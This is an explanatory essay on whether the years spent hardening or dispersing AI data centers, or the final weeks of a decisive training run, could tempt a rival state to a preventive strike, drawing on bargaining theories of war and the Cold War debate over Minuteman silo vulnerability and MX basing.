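# Windows of vulnerability while hardened or dispersed AI compute is being built

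## What AI compute is and why a rival might attack it

AI compute means the specialized chips that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the data centers that house and power them. Developers produce the most advanced models (frontier models) in a small number of very large data centers. Some national-security analysts fear that a state might attack a rival's data centers if it expected the rival's AI to bring lasting dominance, and that the temptation would be strongest shortly before the defender finished protecting the sites or training the model. That period would be a window of vulnerability, a limited time when a defender's assets are exposed and after which people expect them to be safer. American strategists made the phrase familiar in the late 1970s when they argued about land-based nuclear missiles. Whether the idea applies to AI depends partly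 on how developers make models and partly on how states reason about rivals that are growing stronger.

### How developers train a model

A modern AI model is a large network of simple computing units. The connections between the units have numerical strengths, called weights. A developer starts with weights that do nothing useful, feeds the network examples, and adjusts the weights a little each time the output is wrong. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights contain everything the training has produced. They are stored in a file that the owner can copy any number of times, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

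A training run is the period of computation that produces a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage (pretraining) takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. This teaches the pretrained model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Kaplan (2026), of the AI company Anthropic. Developers typically alternate between this later training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so a model has no single point of completion.

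Lee (2025) reports in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that GPT-4, a 2023 model from the company OpenAI, took 90 to 100 days to train. The largest data center at the end of 2025 could have done about 70 runs of that size in the same time. Developers use the extra capacity for bigger final runs and more experiments, so losing a large site would set back research as well as any run under way. The research organization Epoch AI found that frontier training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects them to level off at around nine months, because longer runs make little economic sense. On that trend, frontier runs would reach that length in about 2027, give or take two years.

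Chips fail often in clusters of this size, so developers save a copy of the model's state at intervals, called a checkpoint, from which training can resume. If an attack destroyed the data center, a developer with a checkpoint stored elsewhere would lose only the work done since that checkpoint, plus the time it took to find other chips. The time spent finding chips would probably be much the greater loss.

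### Why the chips sit together, and what protection would mean

In each training step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how the weights should change, pool their results and update the weights before starting the next batch. Slow connections leave expensive chips idle. For this reason, *Thomson* (2026), a report from a developer that rented its chips from several cloud companies, does not treat capacity scattered across regions as a substitute for one well-connected cluster.

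A developer that can lay its own cables can more easily spread a training run across distant sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes a hypothetical ten-gigawatt run across 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated optical fiber. Each step would need about five seconds of computing, and exchanging the results would add less than a quarter of a second, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus wherever they can get the power, because long links add points of failure, complicate scheduling and checkpointing, and require more permits.

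Google has already trained one model, Gemini 2.5, across connected data centers, according to *FoMoE* (2026), though Epoch AI adds that the buildings were near one another. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) describes training across several data centers as increasingly common and gives limits on power and permits as strong reasons. Frontier training is therefore concentrated in a few places for convenience and cost, and it could spread out. It has not done so much yet. Epoch AI's running survey, *AI data centers*, finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

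Data center builders have a financial reason to move fast. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt data center in the United States. They found that a one-year delay would cost it more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its value, which is more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost it. A company facing those figures picks the site where it can start operating soonest. Protection against a foreign military slows construction and brings in no revenue, so in peacetime a company has little commercial reason to pay for it.

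AI data centers are hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they are expensive and slow to build. Connor Martin draws this conclusion in *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026. Seven months earlier, Iranian drones had damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf.

A defender can harden its compute, disperse it or build in redundancy. Hardening makes a site more difficult to damage. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists reinforced construction, underground halls, air defenses and drone jamming, and warns that all of these are costly and may not hold up against a sustained attack. Dispersal spreads compute over many sites so that no single loss is crippling. Redundancy means keeping spare capacity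 and spare copies of data. It worked for ordinary cloud services after the Gulf strikes, when most of Amazon's customers resumed work in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach. Redundancy is harder to provide for a frontier training run, because the developer would need tens of thousands of spare chips as well as a spare copy of the data.

Spreading an AI project across many sites helps protect it from attack only if the remaining sites can carry on when some are lost. If a training run needs all 23 of its sites to keep in step, losing one can halt the run, and the developer has more sites to guard. Newer training methods do tolerate the loss of some hardware partway through. The useful measure is survivable compute. Compute is survivable if enough of it would remain after an attack for the project to continue.

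### The fear that could motivate an attack

A state might attack a rival's computing centers because it fears AI well beyond today's commercial products. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first state to have it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state could impose its will on every rival and keep doing so.

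In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a developer that builds an AI capable of world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, then makes 10,000 copies of it. Even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of advances would fit into a year, and a rival that began a few months behind might never catch up. The leader could then use the same research capacity to develop weapons. Some might let it dominate others while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact. Others, such as a way to find every hidden missile submarine or a defense that stops every missile, might make those deterrents useless, which they call a "strategic monopoly". They warn that merely pursuing such a breakthrough could tempt rivals to act while they still can. To manage this danger, they propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten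 to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

Scholars disagree about whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) collect the objections in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other writers think spies would steal the leader's secrets quickly enough to keep any lead short. A third objection is that change would be slow, because even a brilliant design has to go through procurement and production before it can be used. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no direct evidence to settle the question.

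Whether a state attacks depends a good deal on what its government believes. Rendall and colleagues note that even unfounded worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the research organization RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting lead. But Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government that does so has no motive to strike, even if fear would be justified.

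### Preventive and preemptive attack

A state makes a preventive attack because fighting now looks better than facing a stronger rival later. On 7 June 1981, for example, Israeli aircraft destroyed an unfinished nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Israel's government attacked because of what Iraq might be able to do some years later.

A state attacks preemptively because it believes the other side is about to attack. The standard example is Israel's surprise air strike on Egypt in June 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. In the preceding three weeks, Egypt had moved troops into the Sinai Peninsula, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack, but the strike counts as preemptive because Israel believed an attack was coming.

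An attack on a data center during a training run would almost always be preventive, because training a model is not the start of an assault. This would make the attack harder to defend diplomatically, since most scholars treat preventive war as plain aggression and are more forgiving of preemption. The distinction would be less clear if a government became convinced that its rival meant to use the finished model against it within days.

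### When exposure gives a reason to hurry

Most valuable assets are exposed to attack most of the time. Large cities, for example, have been within reach of nuclear missiles for decades, and no government has concluded from this that it must strike immediately. This is standing vulnerability, in which an asset is exposed and everyone expects it to stay exposed. A window of vulnerability exists only when an asset is exposed now and people expect it to be safer later. For an attacker, the same period is a window of opportunity, a chance to strike that will pass.

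A rival's exposure to attack gives a government a reason to hurry only if the government expects that exposure to shrink. Suppose a government thinks it has an 80 percent chance of crippling a rival's AI project today. If it expects the same chance next year, it can wait to see whether the project stalls, its intelligence on the project improves, or talks make progress, and it can still strike if none of this happens. If it expects the chance to fall to 20 percent by then, each month of waiting makes a strike less likely to succeed.

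AI compute has two possible windows of this kind. One is the years a state spends building protected compute. Until the new sites are ready, the state still depends on its old, exposed ones, while its rival watches the replacements being built. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a large data center would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. Work on that scale is hard to hide, and Epoch AI already tracks data centers around the world using satellite images and building permits.

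The other candidate is the last few weeks of a decisive training run, a hypothetical run that would give its owner a lasting lead. The buildings stay as vulnerable as before, but once the owner has the finished weights, it can copy them to other places and use them, so destroying the original data center no longer removes the advantage. The owner would still need chips somewhere to run the model, so even this window may close less sharply than it seems. Outsiders would also mostly be unable to see it closing, since satellite images cannot show how far a run has progressed.

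The case for thinking these periods unusually dangerous comes down to four premises:

1. The compute is exposed now.
2. The exposure will soon fall.
3. The rival believes that waiting is worse than acting.
4. The expected gain from a strike exceeds its expected cost.

The argument needs all of them. Exposure has the most evidence behind it but contributes the least to it, because exposure that isn't expected to fall is only a standing vulnerability. The expected fall is less certain than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call the cost and timetable of underground data centers daunting, and if a state never finishes the protection, or never seriously starts, its rival faces no closing window.

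The premise about waiting depends on several beliefs. The rival's leaders must think that a decisive advantage is possible, that this project will deliver it, and that the project's owner would use that advantage against them. They must also no longer expect to catch up, steal the weights or reach a bargain. A government could firmly hold some of these beliefs and still prefer to wait.

For leaders who dread waiting, the expected gain from a strike is the chance that it works multiplied by the value of the delay it causes. A developer with checkpoints elsewhere and access to other chips can keep that delay short. The attacker would also risk retaliation, and the two countries at the front of AI development, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive war over AGI and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute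 terms.

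## How the expectation of a closing window can lead to war

Expecting a rival to grow stronger gives a state a reason to worry, but does not by itself explain a war. The rival wants peace while it is still weak, so it has a reason to offer concessions, and a state that can get what it wants through concessions has no need to fight. Any account of why closing windows are dangerous has to explain why those concessions would not be enough.

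### Van Evera's theory of windows

In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera uses "window" to mean a period in which a state's relative strength is falling or about to fall. In his terms, a window of opportunity is a fading chance to attack, and a window of vulnerability is a growing weakness in defense. A state that expects to fall from dominance to helplessness faces both. Windows differ in length. In 1914 German leaders saw a window of about three years, because Russia planned to complete a military build-up by 1917. They also had one of a few weeks, because Germany could mobilize its army a month faster than Russia. Some windows come from economic growth or rearmament, and others from diplomacy, when a state briefly has more allies than it can expect to keep.

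Van Evera uses "window of vulnerability" to describe the position of a declining state, which is the likely attacker. During the Cold War, the phrase referred to the possible victim, whose weapons were exposed until it could protect them. The Cold War sense suits AI compute, where the exposed state is the one still building protection. In Van Evera's terms, that state is rising because its project is becoming harder to stop. Its rival is declining, even if the rival's economy and armed forces are growing, because it is losing the ability to stop the project.

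Van Evera lists seven ways windows raise the risk of war. Most directly, a declining state may start a preventive war to avoid fighting later on worse terms or bargaining later from weakness. It may also take bigger risks short of war, because if an unwanted war resulted, it would at least come at a tolerable time. In July 1914, Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought his country's window was too small to justify choosing war with Russia and France but large enough to justify risking that war to subdue Serbia.

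Van Evera argues that windows make war more likely because they hinder diplomacy, even though a rising state has as much reason to keep the peace as a declining state has to break it. A declining state puts less trust in promises that it won't be able to enforce later. In the 1930s, Arab leaders in Palestine doubted the worth of a settlement with the Zionists, partly because they expected the Zionists to break it once Jewish numbers and power had grown. A rising state hides its aims and grievances to avoid provoking an attack, as Nazi Germany did in its first years of rearmament. Other states then miss the chance to settle with it or deter it.

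Windows also force governments to hurry. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, most American policymakers found the case for an air strike compelling for the first three days, and the naval quarantine that President Kennedy eventually chose took shape only on the fourth day. Under a tighter deadline, he might never have heard of the quarantine option. Because windows make both sides expect war, they can also lead the rising state to move first. Russia's leaders mobilized early in 1914 partly because they knew Germany was considering a preventive war. Even a peaceful shift in power causes trouble later if the stronger state demands privileges to match its new power and the weaker one refuses to give them up.

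The size of a window depends on what the shift in power allows a state to do. Suppose the ratio of forces between two states swings from 1:2 to 2:1. If an attacker needs less than a 2:1 advantage to win, the swing turns a weak state into a potential conqueror. If an attacker needs 3:1, neither state can conquer the other before or after the swing, so there is no window. By the same test, burying a data center closes a window only if a strike on the unburied building would have stopped the project.

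### How a window differs from a first-move advantage

A window of vulnerability is different from a first-move advantage, though people often confuse the two. With a first-move advantage, each side does better by attacking than by waiting for the other to attack, whenever the war comes, so both sides are under pressure. A window puts pressure only on the declining state, which wants any war to come soon, while the rising state wants to delay it. Either condition can exist without the other. For example, two equally matched states whose air forces sit unprotected on open runways have a first-move advantage but no window.

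Van Evera thinks real first-move advantages are rare because they require all of four conditions. The attacker must achieve surprise, the surprise must change the balance of forces, the change must affect who can conquer or defend, and the political backlash must not outweigh the military gain. An attack on AI data centers fits these conditions poorly. A state that destroys its rival's data centers leaves intact the missiles and aircraft the rival would use to hit back, so it gains little safety by going first. It would attack almost entirely because of what it expected the data centers to produce.

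Better warning systems reduce the temptation to strike first by making a surprise attack harder. But they don't reassure a government that fears the position its rival will hold in three years, and they may confirm its fears.

### Why a bargain that both sides prefer can fail

War destroys things that the two sides could otherwise have shared. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two players who must divide $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both would do better with any split that gives each at least $31. More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and let cA and cB be the two states' losses from fighting, as shares of what they are fighting over. Both states then prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − cA and p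 + cB to war. Fearon argues that a theory of war has to explain why states fail to reach such a settlement.

One reason is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and an incentive to bluff. In 1904 Japan's army was better than Russia's leaders believed. They would have had no reason to believe Japan if it told them so, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan.

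A closing window creates a different obstacle, which would remain even if the two sides knew everything about each other. This obstacle is called a commitment problem. A rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future power, because no court or police force can hold it to its promises. Once it has grown stronger, it can demand better terms, and the declining state will accept them because a war would by then go worse for it. A declining state that foresees this may choose to fight now if it thinks a war today would be better than the peace it will later have to accept, even if it does not expect its rival ever to attack.

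Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let M1(t) be what the rising state could secure for itself by fighting at time t, and M2(t) what the declining state could secure. Let B be the present value of everything there is to divide, now and later, and let δ (between 0 and 1) be the weight that the states give to the next period compared with this one. Bargaining must break down if

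δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)].

The left side is the amount of power the rising state gains in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states would save by not fighting. Peace fails when the shift in power is larger than this surplus. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size, because a slow shift gives the rising state time to compensate its rival as the shift happens.

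Powell finds the same mechanism behind first-strike advantages. A state that chooses to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to attack first, which immediately shifts power against it. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) accept that the two cases are strategically equivalent in this sense, although the practical remedies differ.

Better intelligence does not solve a commitment problem and can make war more likely. Powell's example is Britain in 1939. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more certain of what Hitler wanted and concluded that they were unwilling to give it to him. A government that learned for certain that its rival was about to finish a decisive training run might reason the same way.

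*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, chiefly because of commitment problems. The post calls such a war pre-emptive, though a war fought for that reason would be preventive. The argument applies easily if superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, because rivals would have no way to enforce the promises of a state about to gain that kind of power.

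### A two-period example

A small model shows how the argument works and how much it depends on the numbers. Two states divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. The rising state would win a war with probability p1 if they fought today and p2 if they fought tomorrow. The winner takes every prize from then on. War reduces the declining state's payoff by c in each period, starting with the one in which it breaks out.

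If the declining state fights today, it wins both prizes with probability 1 − p1 and pays the cost twice. It can expect

2(1 − p1) − 2c.

If it waits, the most it can receive today is the whole prize, worth 1. Tomorrow the rising state sets the terms, and it will leave the declining state no better off than a war would, which is 1 − p2 − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + (1 − p2 − c) = 2 − p2 − c.

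Fighting today is better if 2 − 2p1 − 2c is greater than 2 − p2 − c, which simplifies to

p2 − 2p1 > c.

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.3 today to 0.9 tomorrow. The left side is then 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the declining state fights if war costs it less than 0.3 in each period.

| Cost of war in each period | Value of fighting today | Value of taking the whole prize today and waiting | Declining state's choice |
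|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.2 | 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0 | 1 + (0.1 − 0.2) = 0.9 | Fight |
| c = 0.5 | 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4 | 1 + (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.6 | Accept |

Tomorrow's value is negative in both rows because the model assumes that the rising state can take the whole of tomorrow's prize and demand a further payment. The declining state makes this payment because it would lose more in a war. If the rising state could take no more than the prize, waiting would be worth 1 in both rows, and the declining state would fight only if c were below 0.2.

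Even at c = 0.2, there are deals that both sides prefer to war. Suppose war also costs the rising state 0.2 in each period. If they split both prizes 70 to 30, the declining state gets 1.4 instead of 1.0 and the rising state gets 0.6 instead of 0.2. The deal fails because the rising state will be able to demand everything tomorrow. It could prevent the war by giving up today's prize and committing to leave its rival a tenth of tomorrow's, which would give the declining state 1.1, but it has no way to make even that commitment binding.

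A two-period model understates the danger of a lasting shift, because today's prize is half of everything at stake. Suppose the states divide ten prizes, one after another, and the shift comes after the first. At c = 0.5, fighting today is worth 10 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 2, while taking all of today's prize and nothing afterward is worth 1, so a cost that kept the peace over two periods no longer does so over ten. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on whether leaders believe an AI lead would last. If they expect to catch up within a year or two, a generous concession today can make up for most of what they stand to lose.

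The result also depends on which state makes the offers after the shift. In Powell's version of the preventive-war model, the declining state does, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. If both care nearly as much about the future as about the present, the declining state fights only when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in its rival's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize's value that war destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the value, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause one, but if war would destroy half, no shift is large enough.

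### When the shift in power is a choice

The standard preventive-war models treat a shift in power as something that happens to the two states, as when one economy grows faster than the other. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue instead that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. The state can therefore decide not to invest, and its rival can try to influence that decision.

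Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails if the rival can see the investment being made. To see why in the two-period example, suppose the rising state can reach 0.9 only by building something, and will otherwise stay at 0.3. At c = 0.2, its rival would rather fight than let it finish. The rising state knows this and prefers a steady 30 percent of each prize (0.6 in total) to a war worth 0.2, so it does not build, and the rival has no reason to attack. At c = 0.5, the threat of war is not credible, so the rising state builds and its rival accepts the result without fighting.

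A state that expects to escape notice may be tempted to build hardened or dispersed compute in secret and reveal it once it is too late to stop. A rival that knows this but cannot tell whether the state is building may attack on suspicion. Suppose again that c = 0.2, and that the rival gets 70% of each prize and the rising state 30% as long as power stays the same. If the rising state is not building, waiting is worth 1.4 to the rival. If it is building, waiting is worth 0.7 today and −0.1 tomorrow, for a total of 0.6. Attacking now is worth 1.0 in either case. The rival therefore does better by attacking once it thinks the chance of a secret program is better than even, though it may then attack a state that was building nothing.

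Suspicion of this kind is hard to remove, because if the rival were sure that no program existed, it would never attack, and a secret program would then be safe to start. Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. In the example, if the cost of war falls from 0.2 to 0.1, a suspicion of about 29 percent is enough to justify an attack, down from 50 percent. Their main case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified largely by weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

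A program to bury or disperse AI compute looks much more like the investments described in *Known Unknowns* than like a shift in power that neither side controls. A government or company has to decide to start the program and keep paying for it for years, and can slow it, stop it, or trade it for something else at any point before it is finished. Construction on this scale is also hard to hide, so a rival that would rather fight than see it finished can say so while the builder still has time to respond. If the rival watches the work and does nothing, that suggests it has decided it can live with the result. On this account, years of visible construction should be safer than an equally large shift that neither side controls.

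This reassurance is limited because an image of a new underground hall does not show how many chips it will hold, whether the owner plans to use it for commercial services or a decisive training run, or whether there is another hall that nobody has noticed. The danger therefore comes more from what a rival suspects than from the construction it can see. Threatening to strike an unprotected site can also backfire by giving its owner more reason to protect it. And a threat works only if the builder believes it, which is doubtful when the builder has nuclear weapons. In that case, the theory predicts that the builder will go ahead and its rival will tolerate it.

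### Objections and replies

In the model, a rising state can sometimes prevent war by gaining power more slowly. Suppose there are three periods, each with a prize worth 1, and war has a cost of 0.35 per period. If the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 after the first period, fighting today is worth 3 × (0.7 − 0.35) = 1.05 to the declining state. Waiting is worth at most 1, because the declining state can get today's whole prize but nothing afterwards, so it fights. If the chance instead passes through 0.6 in the middle period, the declining state is still strong enough then to secure another 0.1. Waiting can then be worth as much as 1.1, and there is no war. But the commitment problem remains, because a builder that promises to go slowly can speed up again once its rival has relaxed. Slowing down works best where the rival can check on progress and still has time to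 act if the pace changes.

Compensation and sharing have a similar limit. A payment made today is certain, but the rising state can give only so much today. The argument that a closing window can lead to war applies when even all of that would not be enough to compensate the other side. Sharing future gains would help more if the sharing were hard to undo. A developer cannot take back a copy of a model's weights it has given away, but a promise to hand over the next model depends on its relations with the other side next year. States could also bargain over the source of the shift by agreeing on how much each may build. Limits on building are more practical for data centers than for populations or economies, whose growth governments cannot simply halt, and the possibility of agreeing on them is a reason not to treat war as the automatic result of a closing window.

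Another objection, that modern war costs too much for a closing window to matter, is weakest when applied to the governments that most fear a rival's AI. In the model, a high enough cost does prevent war, as the second row of the table shows. But in Fearon's framework, leaders measure the costs of war against what they stand to gain or lose. The same destruction is a large cost in a dispute over fishing rights and a smaller one to a government that expects to lose its independence. Nuclear retaliation, however, might be a cost that outweighs even the fear of a rival's AI.

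Leaders may also misjudge which way power is shifting. Van Evera believes they do so constantly, and that they have perceived far more windows than actually existed. Many preventive wars, perhaps most, ended in disaster for the states that began them, and Bismarck called preventive war "suicide for fear of death." That record is a good reason for a government not to start one, but it should do little to reassure a possible target, because a leader who wrongly believes a window is closing behaves just like one who is right.

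Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, raise a harder problem for Fearon's and Powell's models, which imply that rising states should keep the peace because they will be stronger later. Yet Germany and Japan, which Monteiro and Debs count as weak and rising, went to war in the Second World War. Van Evera treats the same two countries as declining, because their leaders thought they were at a brief peak and that their enemies were about to out-build them. A state can be rising over one span of time and declining over another, which makes the theory hard to test and harder to use for prediction. In a contest over AI, a state a few months behind might see itself as catching up or as about to lose for good, and the theory makes opposite predictions for the two cases.

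In the two-period model, the winner of a war keeps the prize from then on, so fighting ends the problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev criticize theories of this kind for not explaining how fighting removes the cause of the war. This gap is serious for attacks on AI compute, because destroying a data center only delays the rival. Unless the attacker can use that time to catch up or reach a settlement, it will face the same decision again, against a rival with much stronger reasons to build underground.

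## The Cold War window of vulnerability

Between 1976 and 1983, Americans argued about a window of vulnerability much like the one AI compute might have. The United States kept 1,054 nuclear missiles in underground silos, most of them Minuteman missiles. Many strategists expected that the Soviet Union would be able to destroy nearly all of them years before a safer replacement was ready. The missiles stayed exposed for longer than most forecasts had predicted, and the Soviet Union never attacked them.

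### How the alarm arose

Silos protected American missiles through the 1960s because Soviet warheads were too inaccurate to hit them. In 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying missiles with several warheads that could each be aimed at a separate target, so one missile could threaten several silos. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), the Soviet land-based force grew by about 500 warheads a year in the mid-1970s. The highest American projection was 14,000 Soviet land-based warheads by the mid-1980s, when American land-based missiles carried about 2,200.

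Paul Nitze, who had held senior posts under several presidents and helped negotiate the first limits on nuclear missiles, made the best-known case for alarm in the January 1976 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes his reasoning. Nitze believed that Soviet leaders did not regard nuclear war as unthinkable, and he cited their plans to protect civilians as evidence. He feared this sequence:

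1. The Soviet Union evacuates its cities or moves their people into shelters.
2. It destroys the American silos with a fraction of its missiles and avoids American cities.
3. The president still has submarines and bombers, but has lost the only missiles accurate enough to hit Soviet silos. The remaining forces can retaliate mainly against cities.
4. The Soviet Union demands surrender and threatens to destroy American cities if the president retaliates.
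5. The president surrenders to save about 100 million American lives.

Nitze thought this outcome extremely unlikely. But he worried that, because both governments could foresee it, Soviet leaders would take more risks around the world and the United States would back down in a crisis, as the Soviet Union had over Cuba in 1962.

Later in 1976 the Central Intelligence Agency let a group of outside experts called Team B reassess its evidence on Soviet forces. Nitze was a member, and the group's grim conclusions reached the press soon after Jimmy Carter won that year's presidential election. Nitze then became a leading member of the Committee on the Present Danger, a bipartisan group of former officials who wanted higher defense spending. He campaigned against SALT II, a treaty that would have capped each side's missile launchers while letting the Soviet Union keep its largest missiles. Ronald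 Reagan, another member of the committee, cited Nitze in radio talks and in an August 1980 campaign speech. By then the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had made the warnings more persuasive, and in November Reagan defeated Carter.

Critics mostly disputed the later steps of the scenario. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in 1978 that the silos were indeed becoming more vulnerable but that Nitze's scenarios were highly implausible. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1980 that striking first would bring political gains only if the war stayed confined to military targets. Soviet leaders would have had to risk their own cities on a guess about how an American president would respond to the largest attack in history.

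### The silo arithmetic

The second step of the scenario rested on a short calculation. Suppose the Soviet Union aims two warheads at each of N silos, and each warhead has a chance p of destroying its silo. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, so the expected number of survivors is

N(1 − p)².

If two warheads are aimed at each of 1,000 silos, and each warhead independently has an 80% chance of destroying its silo, about 40 silos survive (1,000 × 0.2²). If the chance is 60%, about 160 survive. American intelligence projected in 1978 that by 1988 no more than about 17 would survive an attack, which implies a chance of about 87% per warhead under the same assumptions.

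The value of p depends heavily on accuracy. Analysts express accuracy as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle within which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys any silo within a distance R, and misses scatter evenly around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, its chance of success is

1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²).

If R is 300 meters, a value chosen only for illustration, and 15 percent of warheads fail to arrive, about 215 of 1,000 silos survive at a CEP of 250 meters and about 480 survive at 375 meters. An analyst who estimated the Soviet CEP at 250 meters when it was 375 would predict the loss of nearly four-fifths of the force instead of about half.

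Multiplying the two warheads' chances of failure is correct only if the failures are independent. Neither country had fired its missiles over the North Pole, so unmapped variations in gravity along that route might have thrown all the warheads off in the same way. In the extreme case, the second warhead misses whenever the first does, and with p = 0.8, 200 silos survive instead of 40. In a milder case, the shared error makes p either 0.95 or 0.65, with equal likelihood. The average is still 0.8, but two or three silos survive if p is 0.95 and more than 120 survive if it is 0.65. The attacker cannot find out which value is correct without attacking.

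*Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability* (Medalia, 1981), a report for Congress, describes further obstacles. The blast and dust from one explosion could disable other warheads arriving nearby over the next few minutes, an effect analysts call fratricide. To avoid it, the attacker would have to time thousands of warheads precisely. Nobody could rehearse such an attack, and it would have to work almost perfectly the first time. The United States might also launch its missiles before the warheads landed.

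Defenders of the calculation replied that 20 years of satellite measurements and test flights had made the errors predictable. They also argued that deterrence depended on what Soviet leaders believed they could do, so the United States should not rely on problems that Soviet planners might think they had solved. That was a fair reason for caution, but leaders who understood those problems would have had less confidence in an attack than the formula suggested.

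Most American warheads were outside the silos, so even a perfect attack on the silos would not have destroyed them. Nitze himself estimated in 1979 that a first strike would destroy 35 percent of the submarine missiles and half of the bombers. The United States had about 5,000 warheads on submarines in 1983, so by his estimate more than 3,000 would have survived.

### Cures that took longer than the danger allowed

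In September 1979 Carter chose to hide 200 new missiles, called MX, among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. Each missile would move among 23 shelters, with heavy dummies in the empty ones, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter. *The MX Weapon System* (1980), by Congress's auditors, the GAO, gives July 1986 as the planned date for the first missiles and 1989 for the last. In *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, Soule and Davison (1979) expected the existing silos to become vulnerable by the early to middle 1980s and the shelters to be fully working only in about 1990, a gap of at least five years even if the program stayed on schedule.

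A partly built system would have given little protection in the meantime. Medalia illustrates this with 2,700 Soviet warheads, of which 85 percent work and destroy whatever shelter they are aimed at. Applying those assumptions to Carter's plan at different stages gives these results:

| Shelters built | Missiles hidden among them | Missiles expected to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,150 | 50 | 1 |
| 2,300 | 100 | 13 |
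| 3,450 | 150 | 50 |
| 4,600 | 200 | 100 |

As long as the attacker has a warhead for every shelter, it gains little from knowing which shelters hold missiles. Most of the money must therefore be spent before the system provides most of its benefit. Soule and Davison estimated that a system able to preserve 500 warheads would cost $31 billion, and that another $10 billion would raise the number to 2,000. The Soviet Union could also respond by building more warheads. In the study's most extreme case, with 23,000 Soviet warheads, the cost of preserving 1,000 American warheads rose from $35 billion to $63 billion. If Soviet sensors could distinguish missiles from dummies, 200 well-aimed warheads could destroy as many missiles as 4,600 would otherwise.

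The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (September 1981), a report to Congress, identified five feasible ways to base the missile, all with serious drawbacks. It concluded that none was likely to make the MX survivable much before the end of the decade.

A few weeks later, on 2 October 1981, Reagan warned that "a window of vulnerability is opening" and canceled the shelters. He said the Soviet Union could build missiles faster than the United States could build shelters, and just as cheaply. Some MX missiles would go into existing silos, and the government would choose a longer-term solution by 1984. A reporter asked when exactly the window was, since the press had heard both that it already existed and that it would not open until 1984 or 1987. Reagan replied that the country already faced it in some areas, such as the balance of forces in Europe and at sea, which had little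 to do with silos. Another reporter asked why the MX would be safer in silos whose locations the Soviets presumably knew. Reagan said the government would strengthen the silos, but admitted that this protection would not be permanent.

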